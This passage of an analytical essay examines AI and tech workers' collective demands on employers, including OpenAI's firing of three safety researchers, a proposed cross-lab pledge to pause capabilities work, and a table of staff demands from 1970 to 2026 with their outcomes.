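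The letter contains no deadline or threat. The three had already lost their jobs and could not withhold work, so publicity was their main remaining leverage. Their second recommendation is a category condition, and someone would have to judge whether it had been met, because almost any change to how a model reasons could make its reasoning slightly harder to read. The first is easier to check, and whether auditors are hired by the December deadline will partly show if it has been met.

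OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

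OpenAI denied this. It said in a statement carried by KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or link the firings to METR or the breach.

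The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it cannot publish without exposing confidential material or its former employees. But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the three broke "clear policies", while the three wrote that policies for the METR investigation "were being developed in real time". If OpenAI published those policies as they stood in August, outsiders could at least judge whether they were clear.

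The complaint about the line could also be correct even if the dismissals were fair. A researcher still at OpenAI who needs to send METR a document next week can't tell from an unpublished finding which documents are safe to send. Written rules, as in the third recommendation, would help that researcher and make any later dismissal easier for OpenAI to defend.

Wang urged remaining employees to "take a stand now" and warned that more dismissals could follow if they did not. No collective threat from them has become public. A few days earlier, Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) had described elite researchers as leading a rebellion inside their companies. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, relaying an Axios report, described staff as afraid of new internal models and angry that management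 was putting the race first. So the pressure had lasted for months, but still without a stated consequence if companies ignored it.

### A pledge to stop together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published online in May 2026, describes a conditional pledge for staff at seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The pledge is meant to overcome the fear of stopping alone. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every laboratory made the same promise. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to the office and work only on safety.

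A survey would first identify which values of N and K researchers might accept. A secure website would then collect the pledges under real names but keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish a running count for each laboratory without naming the laboratory.

Suppose N is 100 signatures per laboratory and K is three months. Six laboratories have between 100 and 400 signatures each, 1,180 in all, and the seventh has 99, so none of the 1,279 signatories has to stop work. If one more engineer at the seventh laboratory signs, all 1,280 must stop work on capabilities for at least three months, a loss of at least 3,840 person-months of research.

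The pledge is a way for staff to stop work together, and it contains no demand that management could accept. Its trigger is the number of colleagues who have signed, so no act by a company can set it off or satisfy it. If the largest laboratory met every safety demand its staff had ever made while the seventh laboratory's count was still at 99, the hundredth signature would still stop work at all seven. If the largest laboratory instead released a plainly dangerous model, nobody would have to stop until that signature arrived.

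Management could still try to keep the count down. Every laboratory has to reach N, so a single one that stays at 99 would keep the ultimatum from taking effect at the other six. Under the proposal, signers are also expected to withdraw if they leave their laboratory, so firing one would lower the count if the company could find out who had signed.

The "every laboratory" rule removes the worry that a careful company will fall behind a careless one, but it gives the least worried staff a veto. The July letter asked its signers to give up nothing, yet it had hardly any signers from xAI and apparently none from the Chinese companies, so it would have failed even a fairly low N. Leaving out the Chinese laboratories would make N easier to reach, but some Western researchers might then refuse to stop while Chinese researchers carried on.

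The first practical difficulty is that the website would have to confirm that each signer works at a laboratory without alerting the employer. The proposer concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The official membership check in Britain's union procedure avoids this problem, but it relies on a staff list from the employer, which the organisers of a secret pledge could not request.

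Visas are another concern. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, according to figures cited in the proposal. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. If the stoppage lasted three months, a researcher fired in the first week would have to find a sponsor before it ended. The proposer expects that researchers in China could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs.

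The most serious objection to the proposal may be that laboratories could manage without the strikers. One commenter pointed out that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it very little. The commenter also estimated that the less trustworthy laboratories were only two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would not work unless xAI's staff took part. The proposer replied that laboratories still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may be losing this leverage. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Writing code is only part of research, but a strike would do less harm to a company that can automate more of the job.

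A contributor to the online discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* also saw a "shrinking window" for researchers, and thought union contracts already addressed several of these problems through strike funds, immigration clauses and protection against dismissal without just cause. However, a union would take time to build, as DeepMind's staff have found.

The proposer argues that even a pledge that never reached the required number of signatures would be useful. Governments would learn from a high count how many researchers would give up something to slow AI down, and from a low one that they should not leave the industry to regulate itself. The second claim is doubtful, because a low count might only mean that people feared losing their jobs or visas.

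The proposer could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have opened such a pledge to laboratory staff. The closest event in name was a walkout on 20 October to "freeze AI", which Irreplaceable announced in *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, but that campaign was for the general public and had partners such as National Nurses United and the Women's March.

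## Why some demands were met and others were not

The table covers 17 demands that staff made of employers between 1970 and 2026. It leaves out pledges and the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, which was addressed to the US government. The last column gives the latest public information.

| Demand | Kind of condition | Stated consequence | Deadline | Judge of compliance | First result | Status in December 2026 |
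|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970: leave South Africa | Category | Customer boycott | None | None named | Partly met, October 1970 | Largely met in 1977 |
| Google, 2018: cancel Maven | Named project | None | "Immediately" | None named | Partly met, June 2018 | Contract ended in 2019 |
| Google, 2018: never build warfare technology | Category | None | None | None named; Google in practice | Partly met, June 2018 | Reversed in February 2025 |
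| Microsoft, 2018: cancel the ICE contract | Named project | None | "Immediately" | None named | Refused, June 2018 | Refused |
| Google, 2018: drop Dragonfly | Named project | None | None | None named | "No plans to launch", December 2018 | Met by July 2019 |
| Google walkout, 2018: end forced arbitration | Process | None | None | None named | Partly met, November 2018 | Met for employees in 2019 |
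| Google walkout, 2018: staff seat on the board | Process | None | None | None named | Refused, November 2018 | Refused |
| Microsoft, 2019: cancel the Army headset contract | Named project | None | None | Outside board, which staff also requested | Refused, February 2019 | Anduril took over the headset in 2025 |
| Amazon, 2019: zero emissions by 2030 | Category | None; walkout went ahead regardless | 2030 | None named | Partly met, September 2019 | Target is net zero by 2040 |
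| Google, 2020: Gebru's conditions on research review | Process | Leave the company | After a vacation | None named | Refused, December 2020 | Refused; Google changed its review process in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2023: replace the board, reinstate Altman and Brockman | Process | Resign, perhaps, and join Microsoft | "Imminently" | None named; Altman in practice | Mostly met, November 2023 | D'Angelo still a director |
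| AI companies, 2024: right to warn | Process | None | None | None named | Partly met, 2024 | Partly met |
| Google, 2024: drop Nimbus | Named project | Occupy an office until Google agrees | None | None named | Refused, April 2024 | Refused |
| Microsoft, 2024–25: end Azure contracts with Israel's military and government | Category | Disruption until Microsoft agrees | None | None named | Partly met, September 2025 | Partly met |
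| Google and OpenAI, February 2026: no mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | Category | None | None | None named | Partly met by OpenAI | Partly met by OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026: refuse classified work | Category | None | None | None named | Refused, April 2026 | Refused |
| DeepMind, May 2026: recognize two unions | Process | Apply to compel recognition | Ten working days | Central Arbitration Committee | Refused, with talks offered, May 2026 | Ballot pending |

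Seventeen demands are too few for statistical analysis, and someone else might classify several of them differently, but they are enough to show where a simple explanation fails.

### Scarce staff and costly concessions

An employer has good reason to give in to people it cannot replace. Belfield (2020) made this argument about AI researchers in *Activism by the AI Community*, a review of their activism from 2013 to 2019. The paper compares a few prominent campaigns with theories of how expert communities influence policy and how workers bargain with employers, but has no statistical sample. Belfield concluded that the successes had depended on a coherent shared culture and on high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield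 cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

The 2023 OpenAI letter fits this explanation best, because nearly the whole staff signed it and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The Polaroid protest fits it worst. It began with about a dozen employees, and the company got rid of the leaders within months, yet Polaroid restricted its South African sales within weeks of the first posters.

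Influence over colleagues can matter as much as rare skills. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes nine respected Google engineers who refused in 2018 to build an "air gap" for sensitive cloud data. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure government contracts. Other engineers could probably have built it, according to press reports at the time, but Google did not want to alienate or bypass these nine. Google withdrew from the JEDI competition that October, saying it lacked some of the required certifications. The engineers' refusal may have contributed to that decision.

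The second explanation is how much a concession would hurt the company. Boag and colleagues take a rule from the labor organizer Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power". The Google walkout illustrates this because the same 20,000 people made all the demands on the same day, so their strength cannot explain why the answers differed. Google gave up forced arbitration, which probably hurt it little, but refused a board seat for employees, which would have given them a part in running the company.

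The OpenAI directors did not hold out, even though the letter asked them to give up their own seats and control of the company, so the size of a demand does not by itself explain whether it was met. McAlevey's rule can account for this, since the 747 employees who threatened to resign had a great deal of power. But the rule is hard to test. Hundreds of employees and more than 700 outside developers supported the campaign against GitHub's contract with ICE, yet Boag and colleagues conclude that it did not have enough power to win so large a concession. Any refusal could be explained this way, because nobody had measured the campaign's power or the size of the concession beforehand.

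The size of a contract is a poor guide to how much a company would lose by cancelling it. Microsoft refused to cancel its ICE contract even though it was tiny for a company of its size, perhaps because other government customers would have wondered whether their contracts would be cancelled next.

A company can also sign a contract that makes later concessions harder. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the Nimbus contract as an example of contractual protection, because its terms guaranteed continuity of service and shielded it from external pressure. Google and Amazon won that contract in 2021, three years after the Maven protest. Under such terms, a company that dropped the customer could breach the contract as well as lose revenue.

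### Wording, threats and outsiders

The Maven letter is the best evidence that precise wording helps, because the same signers made one precise demand and one vague one. Google let the contract they named lapse, but it answered their demand about "warfare technology" with a narrower policy that it later withdrew. The Nimbus sit-ins are the clearest counterexample. The protesters' demand that Google drop one contract was also clear, but Google refused it and fired about 50 people.

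How specific a demand is seems to affect the kind of answer staff get more than whether they win. Employers refused three of the five demands about a named project. Of the six demands about a broader category, five brought a partial concession from at least one employer. A company can respond to a broad demand by choosing a weak version of it, but it can only keep or drop a contract. The difference may also come partly from the classification, since a vague demand is easier to label "partly met".

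Of the six demands that threatened a consequence, three brought at least a partial concession at first, compared with seven of the eleven that did not. Staff may threaten mainly when they already expect a refusal, so this difference does not show that threats are useless. OpenAI's staff got most of what they wanted by threatening to resign, while Google used Gebru's threat to end her employment.

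Boag and colleagues argue that letters become less effective without a credible threat behind them. In 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1–3% of a workforce could sometimes win through public pressure alone. Companies then learned that they could accept some bad press and wait if employees would do nothing beyond sending a letter. The refusals of 2024 and 2026 mostly fit this account, but Microsoft had already refused its staff in June 2018, the same month Google gave in over Maven.

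Activists themselves doubt that quitting achieves much. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare actions. They placed quitting in the lower half for impact but among the riskiest options. Among kinds of protest, they thought strikes and workplace disruption had the most impact and the most risk. Only five people completed the full exercise, which recorded their opinions rather than actual results.

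The last explanation is outside pressure. Microsoft's September 2025 decision fits it best, coming after more than a year of staff protests but within two months of a newspaper investigation. Boag and colleagues describe a similar sequence at Amazon. In June 2018, about 500 employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. Amazon paused police use two years later, after millions of people had protested George Floyd's murder and IBM had left the market. In 2021, Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

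Microsoft's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the case that least fits the idea that public pressure gets demands met. By July 2018, an online petition against the contract had more than 300,000 signatures, about 500 of them from Microsoft employees, according to a table in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024). The border policy was front-page news, but Microsoft kept ICE as a customer.

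Outside pressure nevertheless has the best record of the five factors. In nearly every case where an employer conceded something, journalists, campaigners, customers or investors were pushing in the same direction as the employees. In 2026 the most powerful outsider, the Pentagon, pushed the other way, which may explain Google's refusal in April better than anything about the letter or its signers.

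### What the archives can and cannot show

Most research on these protests uses one archive, *Collective Action In Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020), which listed 506 actions by tech workers as of its last update in March 2023. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya searched news databases for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee", and added cases that organizers and reporters sent them.

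Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that 25 of the more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020 directly involved AI, and that 10 of those opposed specific corporate contracts. Boag and colleagues divided the 139 entries tagged "ethics" up to 2021 into 150 actions. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, only 11 were protest strikes, and none was a strike by a majority of a company's workers.

Abdalla instead searched American newspapers up to March 2025, looking only at Google and Microsoft. From 11,859 articles he extracted 153 actions, including some by individuals. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of them, petitions and other quiet internal protest another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. A study of letters alone would miss the leaks and lawsuits, which together made up 38% of the actions.

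The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, but Abdalla cautions that newspapers may have covered fewer of them.

None of these counts gives a success rate. The archive records individual actions rather than whole campaigns, so an entry for a petition may not include what the company did two years later. Its coverage is also uneven. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that 58% of the actions took place at seven American corporations, and that they searched only in English. When Abdalla compared the two datasets, only about 40% of the actions overlapped. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but both datasets probably miss many actions.

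Famous cases are an even less representative sample. Suppose staff send 100 letters and win 10 times. If the press reports all 10 wins but only 15 of the 90 failures, a reader will see 10 wins in 25 cases and think letters work 40% of the time. Coverage could also make the success rate look too low, because some wins go unreported, such as when a manager quietly drops a project after two engineers complain.

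Collective Action in Tech, which maintains the archive, describes itself as both an organizing and a research project, so it also has a stake in the records. Its entries are not necessarily wrong, but sympathetic researchers can be too quick to credit employee pressure for an outcome. Boag and colleagues count the "Never Again" pledge as a success partly because the first Trump administration did not pursue a Muslim registry, but the administration might have abandoned the idea anyway.

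Companies rarely explain why they changed course. Crediting staff encourages further demands, as Edwin Land feared at Polaroid, so a company has a motive to cite other reasons, such as its principles, a missing certificate or a newspaper article. Diane Greene's remark about the backlash over Maven is unusually good evidence because she made it to staff and someone leaked it. Organizers have a motive to credit staff pressure, since a victory helps them recruit. The influence of staff probably lies somewhere between the two accounts, and for most cases in the table nobody outside the company can say where.

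### Has staff leverage fallen since 2018?

In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have both tried to unionize the industry, date workers' loss of leverage to 2022. Rising interest rates made employers less willing to spend on staff. Tan and Redwine argue that executives also wanted to curb employee activism and aimed layoffs at groups such as AI ethics and diversity teams. They think organizing reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before concerns about AI revived it.

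Job losses have made the threat to quit less convincing. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, puts tech layoffs at close to 400,000 between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that workers no longer have the alternative jobs they once relied on. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's, so employees who leave Google over its military contract also have few large AI employers to move to.

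Even large petitions now win only small concessions. In 2026, more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a program that records their computer use to train AI models. Meta agreed to let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

However, these conditions arguably affect ordinary engineers much more than leading AI researchers. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that their skills are scarce and that a replacement's training could be out of date before it was finished because the technology changes so fast. They want to organize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable, which suggests they expect their advantage to shrink.

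A strike might do less immediate damage than employees hope. Tan and Redwine point to the New York Times Tech Guild, whose well-organized strike on Election Day failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. Software usually keeps running for a while after its engineers stop work. At an AI laboratory, the harm would come slowly, as rivals released better models.

Belfield's study opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers "individually have a lot of power". Hassabis still led DeepMind when Google signed its classified deal in 2026 over the objections of many researchers. But those researchers had not threatened to leave together, so the deal does not show what such a threat would have achieved. Leverage has clearly fallen for most tech workers, but top researchers have not tested theirs recently. No large group of these scarce researchers has publicly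 threatened to leave together since OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

A refused demand may still strengthen staff later. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) used regression analysis to show that social activism at a company makes labor activism there more likely six months to a year later. The paper's explanation is that protest creates solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. DeepMind's union drive followed this pattern after Google ignored a petition in 2025. However, *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (Redwine and Tan, 2026) warns that union recognition can become a detour, because American campaigns often postpone confrontation until after recognition, and the resulting contracts usually forbid strikes while they are in force.

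### Who should set these lines?

Some people think staff should not have this leverage at all. Some of them argue that elected governments should decide what armies and police may do with technology, a position similar to Satya Nadella's defense of Microsoft's Army contract. They add that engineers may hold political views that most of the country does not share. Others would leave the decision to managers, who are legally responsible for the company, can see all its contracts, and have to weigh the interests of customers and shareholders as well as staff.

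The argument from democracy is strong when a legislature has debated a use of technology and set rules for it. It is weaker when existing law does not adequately cover the use, as with the government's purchases of Americans' location data, or when the officials who want fewer limits are also buying the technology. It hardly applies to Polaroid or Dragonfly, because the people affected could not vote on who governed them. The South African government made Black South Africans carry passbooks, and Chinese officials would have chosen which search terms Google banned.

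Managers know more than most employees, but they stand to gain from the sale. They also may not know what a customer is doing, as the Unit 8200 case showed.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find that workers claim a say on three grounds, which are that a system harms them directly, that they helped to build it, or that they know better than outsiders how it works. Workers whom a system harms have an obvious claim to negotiate over it. Having helped to build a system is a good reason to be allowed to stop working on it, but a weaker reason to decide whether colleagues may continue. Knowing more than outsiders justifies a right to warn the public or a regulator, which is close to what the AI safety signers of 2024 wanted. None of the three grounds clearly entitles staff to veto a lawful contract with an elected government.

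When staff threaten to resign, the company can still refuse their demands and hire other people, so they are not quite claiming a veto. The democratic objection is stronger when those staff are so hard to replace that the company has no real choice. Governments could also give workers a formal role in these decisions. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labor at Columbia University, suggested to Bansal that the law could require companies to fill some board seats with elected worker representatives. Staff would then have a say granted by elected lawmakers.
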